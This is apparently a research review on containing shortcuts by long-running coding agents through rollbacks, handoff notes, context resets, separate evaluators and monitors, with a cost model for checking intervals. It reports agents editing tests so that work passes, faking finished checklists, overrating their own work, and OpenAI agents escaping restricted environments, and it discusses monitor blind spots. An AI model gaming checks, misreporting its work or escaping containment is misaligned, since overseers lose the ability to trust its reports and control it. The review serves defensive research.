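Zhuang and colleagues tested their system on 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task had 5 to 12 requirements that depended on one another. When an agent submitted its work, a program checked the requirements in order and described the first one that failed. The run ended when the agent succeeded or when five submissions in a row failed at the same requirement.

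GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it continued after each rejection. It completed 78.0% when it restarted after each rejection with clean files, a new context and notes on earlier failures, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7%, 43.1% and 51.2% under the same three conditions, although its gap between restarting and rewinding could be due to chance. AgentRewind's lead over the best alternative was modest on short runs and much larger on longer ones.

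The researchers also tried a small monitor, with about four billion parameters, that blocked actions it judged unsafe. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 34.1%, which suggests that many of the blocks were false alarms. The system also blocked an action whenever it couldn't read the monitor's verdict. One blocked action does look like a shortcut, because the agent was about to rewrite a reference file that it had been instructed to treat as evidence. The monitor blocked this even though the tests already passed.

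A more controlled comparison used two identical copies of the files and context from each of 50 runs that had failed when the agent continued. The agent was asked to try a different approach in both copies, but could rewind in only one. It recovered 30% of the runs with rewind and 8% without it.

Removing any one part of the system eliminated most or all of its benefit:

| Version | Tasks completed |
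|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| No rewind (continue) | 62.2% |
| Without notes | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than not rolling back at all. The agent read a history that ended before its mistake, while the files still contained the results of that mistake. Pakhomov and colleagues found the same kind of harm when they cleaned an agent's history but left the wrong value in place.

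The researchers set the temperature to zero, so an agent without notes would usually repeat its earlier decision. This may explain its poor result. Like resampling, a rollback without notes needs some randomness to work, so it might do better at a higher temperature. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), an agent that retried questions without any notes raised its success rate from 36% to 50%.

### When to return

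AgentRewind leaves this decision to the agent, and prompts it to consider going back after each rejected submission. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, also let the agent ask for a rollback, but a separate reviewer, which uses the same model, decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also inspects the run on its own schedule. After each review that lets the run continue, it gives an urgency score $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and the next scheduled review comes after

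$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

steps. With the default limits of 4 and 8, a score of 1 means another review in four steps and a score of 0 means eight.

This flexible schedule worked better than a fixed one. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments that agents run with text commands, DeepSeek-V3 completed 76.75% of the tasks with the flexible schedule and 69.00% with the fixed one. The fixed schedule led to more rollbacks, so rolling back more often did not in itself improve results.

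Neither system is likely to react to a successful shortcut. The reviewer checks whether an agent is stuck, for example repeating actions that have no effect, and treats new observations as progress. After step 40 of the migration, the test passes and the agent moves on to new work, so the run appears to be going well. An agent that took the shortcut deliberately has no reason to ask for a rollback. To use either system against shortcuts, a company would have to add a monitor that can trigger a rollback itself.

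### How far back to go

One of AgentRewind's tasks shows what a full restart loses. The agent had to repair faults in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and then build a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately broken, and the agent had to leave them unchanged so that the library would keep rejecting them.

GPT-5.4 mini tried this task under three strategies. When it continued after errors, it repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six broken files with valid ones. It later made new broken files. This was close to a shortcut, because the library rejected the new files as required but their contents didn't match the originals. The run ended with 9 of the 10 requirements met.

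Each restart restored the original files but erased the agent's finished repairs. Over 26 restarts, the agent kept failing in different ways, such as damaging the broken files or leaving out a required changelog entry. The last attempt met 8 requirements.

With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake with the setting. It then rolled back to just before it ran the catalogue program. This restored the six files and kept the repairs. The agent continued with a note warning about the setting and met all 10 requirements.

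Yu and colleagues turn this idea into a rule. One model call narrows the search to a range of checkpoints from $l$ to $u$ that probably contains the cause of the failure. Another call then tries to choose

$$r^* = \max\{\, i \in [l, u] : \text{restoring checkpoint } i \text{ removes the fault} \,\}$$

The checkpoint has to be free of the fault so that the agent doesn't run into the same failure again. The latest such checkpoint preserves the most work.

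On the 271 ScienceWorld tasks, the complete method, with both rollback and notes, completed 76.75%. Rollback without notes completed 69.37%, notes without rollback completed 70.48%, and an ordinary agent with neither completed 67.89%. Combining rollback and notes therefore improved completion by much more than the sum of their separate gains. The complete method averaged 0.92 rollbacks and 9.85 extra model calls per task, and about seven of those calls were reviews.

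The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed with each of three ways to respond to failure. Zhuang and colleagues used the same strategies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, as in their main trial. In the ScienceWorld rows, all three agents received notes, including the one that never went back to an earlier state.

| Tasks and model | No return | Full restart | Chosen checkpoint |
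|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind's 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 78.0 | 87.8 |
| AgentRewind's 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7 | 43.1 | 51.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 83.1 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 75.64 | 71.59 | 79.70 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-14B | 33.95 | 35.79 | 36.67 |

Returning to a chosen checkpoint had the highest success rate in every row, but a full restart did worse than continuing without going back in two of the five. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents that continued met an average of 88.7% of each task's requirements. Many of their failed runs probably needed only a small repair, whereas a restart made the agent do everything again. The ScienceWorld rows are a fairer test of how far back to go, because the restarting agent had the same reviewer and the same kind of notes as the agent that returned to a chosen checkpoint. In the AgentRewind trial, the two agents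 had different kinds of notes.

### Choosing a checkpoint after a shortcut

When an agent takes a shortcut, the right checkpoint depends on which fault the rollback is meant to remove. For the altered test, the latest suitable checkpoint is just before step 40, but the agent then faces the same failing test and may take the same shortcut. For the faulty rounding code, which the agent might have written at step 22, it is just before step 22. The agent may write the code correctly this time, in which case no test fails. If a reviewer finds the shortcut at step 300, rolling back to step 40 already discards about 260 steps, so going back another 18 loses little more work.

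The monitor may also miss the seed and flag a later shortcut. If it catches 80% of shortcuts and its misses are independent, the first shortcut it flags in a long chain will follow a missed one 20% of the time. If the monitor misses a shortcut at step 40 and flags one at step 280, a rollback to step 279 would leave the original edit in the files and the context. Resampling works poorly in a contaminated context, so the harness has to return to a point before the seed. It should therefore search the whole run for earlier shortcuts before it chooses a checkpoint, preferably with a different monitor.

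A subtask restart could save some of the work a rollback would lose. In the Astropy example the two had the same effect, because the catalogue was the latest part of the work. In the invoicing project, a rollback from step 300 to step 39 would also discard the deployment scripts the agent had written in between, while a subtask restart would keep them and redo only the invoicing code.

Neither trial tested a restart that keeps later work, and AgentRewind's tasks show why such a restart can be difficult. In each task, later parts had to quote values that earlier parts had produced, so redoing an early part could leave the later ones out of date. If the agent redid only the invoice totals, the monthly statements might still contain the old totals. The harness would have to identify which later work depends on the discarded part and redo that as well.

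### Effects that a rollback cannot undo

Suppose the agent emailed invoices to customers at step 120. A rollback to step 39 can't recall the emails, and it erases the agent's record of sending them, so the agent may send them again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) calls this an unrecorded external effect and notes that agent systems have no general way to keep outside services consistent with their checkpoints.

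*ACRFence* (2026) tested whether an agent repeats an irreversible action if the system restores a checkpoint afterward. Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, repeated the action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without one.

An outside service can often recognise and ignore an exact repeat of a request, but a model seldom writes the same request twice. If the model repeats a payment with a new reference number, for example, the bank will treat it as a new payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of them provided any rollback. It recommends that systems record irreversible effects and reuse the recorded result after a restore, so the agent doesn't send the request again.

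Dong and colleagues suggest that outside services could support reversible transactions, that the harness could hold back outputs, or that a later action could compensate for an earlier one, as a refund does for a payment. Holding back outputs is the simplest choice for the invoicing agent, whose emails could wait in a queue until someone has checked its work. If the agent has already sent some emails, the harness should keep a list of them through the rollback. The list is unlikely to teach the agent a shortcut, because it records only what left the system.

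### How long checkpoints take

Saving and restoring a run takes little time. In tests on software repair tasks, DeltaBox took an average of 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and 1.86 milliseconds to restore one. It saved checkpoints while the agent waited for the model's next reply, so saving did not delay the agent. DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed, which in an average step was about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the program memory.

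Two other systems, E2B and CubeSandbox, save a whole virtual machine. E2B took 1.07 seconds to save and 0.42 seconds to restore, and CubeSandbox took 0.84 and 0.64 seconds. Restoring by copying the files back and repeating the earlier commands took 14.2 seconds each time.

These differences matter for programs that try many alternative paths. The test runs averaged almost 28 restores each, and saving and restoring took up more than 40% of the running time with E2B and CubeSandbox. Even a 14-second restore would add very little to the running time of an agent that goes back once or twice in five days. For such an agent, the main drawback of a rollback is the work it has to repeat.

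### What a note can teach the next attempt

Notes greatly improved success in both trials, but a wrong note can undo the benefit of a rollback. In one run that Yu and colleagues describe, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop in a simulated house. It first picked up a hand towel. It could carry only one object, so when it tried to take the cloth, the simulator returned "Nothing happens." The notes then included the false claim that the agent couldn't interact with the cloth.

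The fourth rollback finally returned the agent to a point where its hands were empty. Because the cloth seemed to be ruled out, it picked up the hand towel again and repeated the failure. Six of its nine rollbacks went to the same checkpoint, and it ran out of steps without finishing. By then, four notes wrongly ruled out the cloth. *CoMem* (2026) observes that notes tend to repeat a single explanation when the model that failed also writes them.

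With shortcuts, an accurate note can do just as much harm as an inaccurate one. Yu and colleagues instruct the note-writing model to record each goal that the abandoned attempt reached and how it was reached. This is sensible for a science experiment, but for the migration the note might read "Invoice test passes after changing the expected total", which would present the shortcut to the next attempt as a proven method.

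*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common safeguard against bad notes, which is to require specific evidence for each one. This would help with the note about the cloth, because nothing in the run showed that the cloth was the problem. It would not exclude the note about the test, because the test did pass after the edit.

Notes about honest failures may also lead an agent to a shortcut it hasn't yet tried. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models a task that they could complete only by editing a checklist to make unfinished research look finished. After each failed attempt, the model saw its low score, reflected on how to improve and tried again with its earlier attempts and reflections in the context.

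GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 separate first attempts, but it edited it in 2% of the runs with reflection. GPT-4o edited it in 0.2% of its first attempts. The highest rate with reflection among the four models tested was 97%. More capable models generally found the shortcut sooner and more often.

This is the closest evidence on whether an agent can learn shortcuts from notes, but it probably exaggerates the risk. The task had no honest solution, and the models saw their scores and full earlier attempts as well as their reflections. The models are also more than two years old. Vaid's experiment, in which notes alone raised cheating only slightly, is probably a better guide to the effect of an ordinary handoff.

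The notes in AgentRewind's restart condition seem riskier than most. After each failed attempt, the software recorded which check had failed, the full feedback on it, and an instruction not to repeat fixes that had left the check failing. These records grew to several hundred lines on some tasks. An agent that reads so much about one check may focus on passing it rather than on solving the underlying problem. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) uses a safer approach for one set of command-line tasks, forbidding the note-writing model to guess at the hidden tests or copy task-specific answers.

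We also can't rely on the agent to identify its own shortcuts in these notes. When Prasad and colleagues asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it, 56.3% of runs contained a shortcut, compared with 55.6% without that request.

A disadvantage of warning a model not to edit tests is that the warning mentions a way to cheat. Hu and colleagues trained models under instructions that described and prohibited several cheats. The prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating but didn't prevent it.

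After a full rollback, the test file is already repaired, so the notes can leave out the shortcut. A useful note about step 40 would contain only what the first attempt revealed about the task: "The invoice code rounds each line. It should round the sum." This note makes the honest solution easier to find without mentioning the test.

The rollback also makes the test file writable again, so the agent can cheat again. The harness should make the file read-only before the agent resumes. Of the individual protections Thaman tested, stricter separation between the agent and the grader reduced exploits the most (by 41.5%), followed by limits on file access (36.9%).

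### Measuring shortcuts after a rollback

No published trial appears to have counted shortcuts after a rollback. Roth and colleagues measured how often agents repeated a shortcut, but only within a single, uninterrupted context. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) measured cheating after monitor-based interventions, but these took place during training.

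Task success is a poor measure of how often agents take shortcuts. In the AgentRewind trial, a run counted as a success if its final files passed the hidden checks, even if the agent had taken a shortcut. Rewinding let agents make more submissions, and they could learn more about the checks from each rejection. Zhuang and colleagues made their tasks hard to fake, since an agent that skipped an early part would lack values it needed later. But some of the extra successes with rewinding could still have come from shortcuts that the checks missed.

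A direct test could borrow the design of the paired recovery experiment. Researchers would collect runs in which an agent had just taken a shortcut, and make three identical copies of each. The agent would continue in the first copy, return to an earlier checkpoint without notes in the second, and return with notes in the third. They would count later shortcuts separately from task success. The study of monitors during training already scores its programs this way, with a category for correct solutions that also overwrite the tests.

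Vaid's results suggest how large such a test would have to be. If rollback reduced the rate of later shortcuts from 70% to 32%, about 25 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If notes raised the rate from 32% to 39%, detecting the increase would take about 730 runs in each group.

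## Context resets in working agent systems

When an agent's context fills up during a long run, the developer has to decide what the agent still sees. That decision also affects whether an early shortcut stays in the context.

### What each method keeps

Compaction replaces earlier context with a summary. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers published by Anthropic, tested what one such summary preserved. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read eight documents about research on ageing, roughly 329,000 tokens, which compaction replaced with about 2,800 tokens. A search of the summary found all three of the main facts checked, such as the typical lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three figures checked from the documents' appendix tables.

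Six items from one run are weak evidence, but most summaries probably lose details in this way. After compaction, the invoicing agent's summary would probably still include the fact that the invoice tests pass, but not that the agent had changed 107.50 to 107.49, which could expose the false conclusion. A developer can replace the default summary instructions, for example to ask for a list of every test file the agent has edited.

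He also describes a lighter method that replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and normally keeps the record of each tool call. The invoicing agent would then still see its command to edit the test, but not the output that showed the original failure.

| Method | Keeps | Drops | The step-40 edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of the run so far | Exact wording and most details | Probably reduced to "invoice tests pass" |
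| Clearing tool results | Messages and records of tool calls | Old results, such as file contents | Still visible as a command |
| Context reset | The task, the handoff and the files | The whole conversation | Still in the test file, and perhaps in the handoff |
| Separate evaluator | The agreed criteria and the finished work | The builder's conversation | Found only if the evaluator checks the totals independently |

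Editing the context makes the next request more expensive. According to Anthropic, input that the service has already processed and stored costs a tenth of the normal rate, but a change near the start of the context makes the stored version of everything after it unusable. If the harness deleted the step-40 messages from the early part of a 150,000-token context, input for the next request would cost up to about ten times as much as usual, and later requests would return to the lower rate.

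A system can delete something from an agent's context and still keep a record of it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores every event of a run in a log outside the context. The harness can retrieve any part of the log and edit what it retrieves before the model reads it. A monitor could therefore search the whole run for the seed shortcut even after the shortcut is gone from the agent's context. But the agent may also reread the shortcut unless the harness withholds that part of the log.

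### Handoff files

After a reset, the new agent depends on what the previous agent left behind. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a setup in which a first agent turns the user's request into a list of features, starts a progress log and sets up a Git repository. When the request was for a copy of the claude.ai website, the list contained more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing.

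Each later agent starts with an empty context and works on one feature. The Anthropic engineers Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe the routine in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. The agent reads the progress log, checks that the application still runs, picks a feature marked as failing, builds it and tests it in a browser. If the feature works, the agent saves the code and marks the feature as passing.

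The feature list solved a problem that Anthropic had seen late in projects, when a new agent would notice how much already worked and declare the job done. But the list can also preserve a shortcut. Agents choose only from features marked as failing, so if one agent wrongly marks "invoice totals" as passing on the first day, no later agent will choose it.

The Git history is a more reliable part of the handoff because it contains the agent's actual changes, not just its description of them. A commit message such as "fix invoice rounding test" may be misleading, but anyone who opens the commit can see that the agent changed the expected total. A harness could have a reviewer inspect every past change to the test files before each new agent starts.

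Prabaker and Wilson also recommend a log of what the agent tried, which bugs the evaluator found, and whether each fix worked. Such a log, like the notes in the rollback trials, could record the step-40 edit as a fix that worked.

Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a simple working version of this setup in an evening with a short script and a task file. One popular version, the Ralph Wiggum loop, repeatedly gives an agent the same prompt, with a new context for each task. The Claude Code plugin of the same name instead keeps the agent in one session and compacts the context. This difference determines whether the agent's earlier messages are still there to influence it, and a company choosing between the two by name could easily overlook it.

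### Separate evaluators

Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can easily see that it is mediocre. Its system for building applications therefore has three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests the result. In the first version, the generator and evaluator agreed before each stage on what would count as finished. They set 27 criteria for one stage, the level editor of a game-making program. If the work fell short on any part of the evaluator's scoring scheme, the generator had to try again.

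The evaluator clicks through the application in a browser, as a customer would, which helps guard against shortcuts like the one at step 40. An evaluator that issued an invoice and calculated the total from the company's rounding rule would find the missing cent, whatever the test file contained.

Some of the faults the evaluator found look like shortcuts. In a music program that the system built, the record button switched on and off but didn't record anything. The evaluator still listed this fault in its second round of feedback. Anthropic doesn't report whether the generator was trying to pass off the feature as finished or just hadn't implemented recording yet.

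A separate evaluator can still be lenient. Early versions found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It took several rounds of reading the evaluator's logs and rewriting its prompt before its judgements seemed reasonable to the engineer who built the system.

The team also tried showing the evaluator a record of the generator's work, but preferred to give it a structured handoff because, according to Prabaker, seeing the generator's reasoning can lead the evaluator to share the generator's mistaken confidence. Similarly, most of Hu and colleagues' verifiers accepted more hacks after learning that the tests had passed.

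The evaluator could also ask for a fresh start when the work stopped improving, and the agents discarded large amounts of work surprisingly readily. This is similar to a subtask restart, but it is triggered by poor quality, so a successful shortcut would probably not trigger it.

### What the full system cost

Anthropic added resets mainly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rushed to finish its work as it neared its context limit. The company calls this "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't stop it. Resets did, but they made the harness more complicated, used extra tokens and added delay. Anthropic gives no separate figures for these drawbacks.

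Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) compares a single agent with the full three-agent system on a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took 6 hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system's games were playable, though they had some faults.

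The system cost about 22 times as much. The extra money went to planning, evaluation, repairs and a more ambitious program, with 16 features built over ten stages. Resets didn't add to the cost, because Anthropic had already dropped them from this version.

A later version used Claude Opus 4.6 to build the music program in 3 hours and 50 minutes for $124.70. Three rounds of evaluation cost $10.39 (8% of the total), about a quarter of the $42.77 (34%) spent on the two rounds of further building that followed the evaluator's feedback.

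These figures come from single runs, and Anthropic, which sells the models, also judged the results. They are good evidence that a planner and an evaluator can make a large application work better, though at a high price. They don't show whether resets stop shortcuts from spreading, because Anthropic did not count shortcuts or compare otherwise identical runs with and without resets.

### When a model no longer needs the reset

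When Anthropic ran its earlier system on Claude Opus 4.5, the system no longer finished too early. The company concluded that the resets had become "dead weight" and replaced them with one continuous session and automatic compaction.

Exactly when this happened is uncertain. In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson place the change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's 2025 article also reported that Opus 4.5 with compaction failed to build a production-quality web application from a short prompt. But that agent had no detailed plan or evaluator, which may explain the failure better than the lack of resets.

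Compaction works better with newer models. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how large a compaction budget Anthropic gave it. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better choices about what to remember, although the newer models are probably also better at searching.

A measure built around one model's weakness can become useless overhead with the next model. Anthropic recommends testing these measures again whenever a new model arrives. After a drastic simplification made the results worse, its engineer removed one component at a time and checked what changed.

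That method detects only the effects the developer measures. An agent that stops work early is easy to notice, but a successful shortcut looks like progress. Resets may have limited the spread of shortcuts as a side effect. Vaid's experiment makes this plausible, because an earlier cheat had much less effect when a fresh agent took over with only notes. A team that looked only at the quality of the finished application could remove resets without noticing that it had lost this protection. A company should therefore compare shortcut rates with and without resets on the new model before dropping them.

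Prabaker and Wilson's account is the most recent detailed description of Anthropic's practice, but it ends with Opus 4.6, and several newer Claude models have appeared since. For Opus 4.6, the engineers used a continuous session with compaction, although they warned that summaries lose information and can drift from what happened. Wilson advises choosing between fresh and continuous sessions by testing both on the task at hand, and Prabaker still sees some uses for resets. Claude Code's documentation from September 2026 describes commands for both compacting a conversation and clearing it.

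### Rewind features in coding agents

Claude Code's rewind menu comes closest to the research systems for rollback, but Anthropic designed it for a person working alongside the agent. The program creates a checkpoint before each user prompt. If the company gave the invoicing agent one prompt and left it to work for five days, the only checkpoint would be at the beginning. A harness that sent a new prompt for each subtask would have more checkpoints to return to.

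Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Besides changes made through shell commands, a rewind misses:

- most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of the work
- most edits by people or by other sessions running at the same time
- files that are links to other files, which the program skips with a warning

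The gap in coverage of subagents' edits matters in long projects, where an agent may delegate much of its work. If a subagent altered the invoice test, restoring both code and conversation would usually remove the main agent's memory of the work but leave the altered test in place. That combination caused harm in the AgentRewind trial. Anthropic advises users to revert subagents' edits with Git.

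The same menu lets the user summarise the conversation before or after a chosen point and specify what the summary should focus on. A user could use this as a simple form of scrubbing by selecting the messages around step 40 and asking for a summary that leaves out the method. But the original messages stay in the session's transcript, where the agent can still look them up, and the files don't change.

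Other products have similar limits. Checkpoints in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents cover changes made with three specific editing tools but miss those made through shell commands. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* also lets users restore code, conversation or both, and it too misses changes made through shell commands. In Amazon's Kiro, checkpoints disappear when the session ends and don't cover files outside the working folder. A company that wants to undo a shortcut reliably would do better to save the agent's whole working environment from outside.

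### What OpenAI did after detecting misbehaviour

OpenAI has described several cases in which its agents broke out of restricted environments or got around other limits. Not all of these cases involved shortcuts, but they show how one large developer responds after detecting a problem.

*OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a commentary by thezvi that quotes OpenAI's July 2026 report at length, covers an internal model built to work alone for long periods. After detecting unwanted behaviour, OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access. It also reran the model in a small set of the environments where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

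OpenAI paused training for the second time in September after another escape by its AI agents, Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). A kill switch had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

OpenAI has also changed how it handles individual sessions. In March, its monitor reviewed sessions only after they had ended and sent suspicious ones to people (Tarre, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026). That was too late to stop one bad action from leading to another in the same session. The monitor OpenAI described in July watches the whole run as it happens. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

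A pause prevents further damage while someone investigates, but it doesn't repair the context or the files. If the alarm was justified, the user still has to decide whether to roll the run back, scrub the context or start again.

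## Weighing cost against risk in a run of several days

The choice between rolling back, scrubbing and starting again depends on how many further shortcuts each would prevent and how much work each would lose. Nobody appears to have measured both in a run that lasts for days. A simple model with assumed inputs can still show which inputs matter most, and roughly when each option prevents enough shortcuts to justify the lost work.

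### The expected number of shortcuts

Suppose the invoicing agent works for 100 hours over its five days and takes $S$ seed shortcuts in that time. Suppose also that each shortcut, seed or not, directly causes $n$ more on average. The seeds then cause $Sn$ shortcuts, those cause another $Sn^2$, and so on. If $n$ is below 1, the expected total is

$$S + Sn + Sn^2 + \dots = \frac{S}{1-n}$$

$n$ is the within-run equivalent of the propagation factor between agents. With $S = 2$ and $n = 0.8$, the total is 10 shortcuts, eight of which come from contagion.

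Now add a monitor that catches a share $c$ of the shortcuts, and a repair that prevents a share $b$ of what each caught shortcut would have caused. The average number of new shortcuts falls to

$$n' = n(1 - cb)$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $b = 0.9$, $n'$ is 0.224 and the total is 2.6. If the monitor catches only 40% ($c = 0.4$), $n'$ is 0.512 and the total is 4.1. These catch rates are close to the 82% and 44% that Bercovich and colleagues measured with and without the agent's reasoning. The values of $S$, $n$ and $b$ are guesses.

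The total counts every shortcut the agent takes, including those the harness later repairs. Repairs can't bring the total below $S$, because they come too late to prevent the seeds. Only measures that act earlier, such as resampling or a read-only test file, reduce the number of seeds.

The next table shows the expected total for other values of $n$, with two seeds and $b = 0.9$.

| $n$ | No intervention | 40% caught | 80% caught |
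|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.2 | Grows until the run ends | 8.6 | 3.0 |

The better monitor prevents less than half a shortcut per run at $n = 0.2$ and 37 at $n = 0.95$. When contagion is strong, the weaker monitor also prevents most shortcuts, so a company that suspects a high $n$ shouldn't wait for an excellent monitor.

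Individual runs would differ a lot from the average. If follow-up shortcuts occur independently at random (a Poisson distribution) and $n = 0.8$, 45% of seeds cause no further shortcuts, while a few start long chains. About one run in five would contain only its two seeds, so a team that inspected a handful of runs could easily conclude that shortcuts don't spread.

The formula for $n'$ also assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch any shortcut. Suppose it always misses one kind, which makes up 20% of the seeds, and always catches the rest. If each shortcut causes only more of its own kind, the missed seeds grow from 0.4 to 2.0 shortcuts and the others from 1.6 to about 1.7. The total is 3.7 instead of 2.6. More importantly, 2.0 undetected shortcuts remain in the finished work, compared with 0.5 if the misses were random.

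### Late detection and chains that grow

A repair prevents 90% of the follow-ups only if it comes early. Suppose a shortcut's follow-ups occur evenly over the next three hours. If the harness finds the shortcut after 18 minutes, 10% of them have already happened, so $b = 0.9$. If the harness takes 90 minutes to find it, $b$ is 0.5, and the total with an 80% catch rate is 3.8. After three hours, all the follow-ups have happened, so the total is 10 however good the monitor is.

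Late detection probably matters less in some channels than in others. The doctored invoice test can mislead the agent on the fifth day as easily as on the first, so repairing it on the second day still prevents much of the harm. A message in the context may do most of its harm within hours, before compaction reduces it to a line in a summary.

A late rollback can also remove shortcuts the agent has already taken. If the harness returns to a point before the seed, it discards the whole chain within the run, including shortcuts that the monitor missed. Long chains are also easier to notice. A monitor that catches 80% of shortcuts misses a lone shortcut one time in five, but if its misses are independent, it misses every shortcut in a chain of five only about once in 3,000 chains.

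If $n$ is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit except the end of the run or a lack of further opportunities. With $n = 1.2$, two seeds lead to about 64 shortcuts by the tenth round of follow-ups. A repair stops this growth if

$$cb > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

An 80% catch rate and 90% prevention are enough to prevent runaway chains for any $n$ below about 3.6. Without a repair, about 69% of chains would still die out by chance at $n = 1.2$, so a run without a runaway chain is weak evidence that $n$ is below 1.

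### How often to check

Checking more often takes more time but limits how much work a shortcut can spoil. Supercomputer operators face the same trade-off. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2016), in *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications*, describe a machine with 100,000 nodes that each fail once a century on average, so the machine has a failure about every nine hours. Some faults are silent errors, such as a flipped bit that corrupts a result without stopping the program.

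Like a silent error, a shortcut doesn't stop the run, so later checkpoints contain the damage. The simplest remedy is to check the work just before saving each checkpoint, and to save only if the check finds no problems.

Let $C$ be the time to save, $V$ the time to check, $M$ the mean time between faults and $W$ the amount of work between checks. Saving and checking add $(C+V)/W$ to each minute of work. The chance of a fault between two checks is about $W/M$. The harness finds the fault only at the next check, so the agent has to redo all $W$ minutes. As a share of the work, the overhead is

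$$H(W) = \frac{C+V}{W} + \frac{W}{M}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval and the overhead at that interval:

$$W^* = \sqrt{(C+V)M}, \qquad H^* = 2\sqrt{\frac{C+V}{M}}$$

If saving and checking together take two minutes, and ten shortcuts occur in 100 hours (one every 600 minutes), the best interval between checks is about 35 minutes and the overhead is about 11.5%. Half of that overhead goes to saving and checking and half to repeated work. The exact interval matters little, since checking every 20 minutes or every hour would raise the overhead only to about 13.3%.

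Young's 1974 formula, which engineers still use for crashes, has an extra 2 under the square root because a crash loses, on average, only half an interval of work. A crash is obvious at once, and *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) explains that it comes on average halfway through an interval. With the same inputs, Young's formula gives an interval of 49 minutes and an overhead of 8.2%. Daly later refined it to include recovery time.

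If 5% of checks wrongly flag good work and the harness always rolls back, the agent needlessly repeats about 5% of its work. These false alarms raise the overhead to roughly 16.5% and cause nearly half of all rollbacks. A second, slower check before each rollback could prevent most of this repeated work. If it took five minutes, it would add about 1.5% to the overhead. Changing the interval between checks wouldn't help much, because longer intervals mean fewer false alarms but more repeated work for each one.

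Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested this kind of calculation on a language model. GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each of which needed the previous result, and got about 4.9% of steps wrong. A program checked the result after every $k$ steps and returned the model to the last accepted result if it found an error. For a chain of $N$ steps, the expected cost in model calls is

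$$T(k) = \frac{N}{k}(k+v)(1-\varepsilon)^{-k}$$

where $v$ is the price of a check and $\varepsilon$ the error rate. When the price was 1, 4 or 16 calls, the cheapest interval among those tested was 4, 8 or 16 steps, as the formula had predicted. Zhao and colleagues then fixed their choice in advance for 100 new chains. It was the cheapest policy that met their reliability target, and its cost matched the forecast of 25.2 calls per chain.

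This is good evidence that the square-root rule works for a model's honest errors. But the program's checks were perfect because it could compute the right answers, and no monitor for shortcuts is nearly as accurate.

### Where agents differ from supercomputers

An agent may redo work faster than it did it the first time. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) interrupted coding agents and compared recovery with and without a particular checkpoint. Across the ten tasks the agents solved, the first checkpoint protected 156.5 seconds of work and shortened recovery by 100 seconds. A second checkpoint, one step later, protected 41.8 seconds of work but saved no measurable time compared with falling back to the first.

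If redoing an interval takes only 64% as long as the original work, as the first checkpoint suggests, the best interval rises to 43 minutes and the overhead falls to 9.2%. The second result is harder to apply to a run of several days because it comes from runs with only three or four steps, with about three-quarters of the work in the first, and the interruptions were simulated crashes. After a shortcut, a checkpoint is also valuable because it predates the shortcut, even if it saves no time.

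An agent that returns to the same failing test may well cheat again, whereas a flipped bit rarely recurs when a computer repeats a calculation. If half of the agent's retries end in another shortcut, each fault leads to two intervals of repeated work on average. The best interval then falls to about 24 minutes and the overhead rises to 16%. A uniform fault rate is also a simplification, since Zhao and colleagues found that even arithmetic errors were much more common at some steps than at others.

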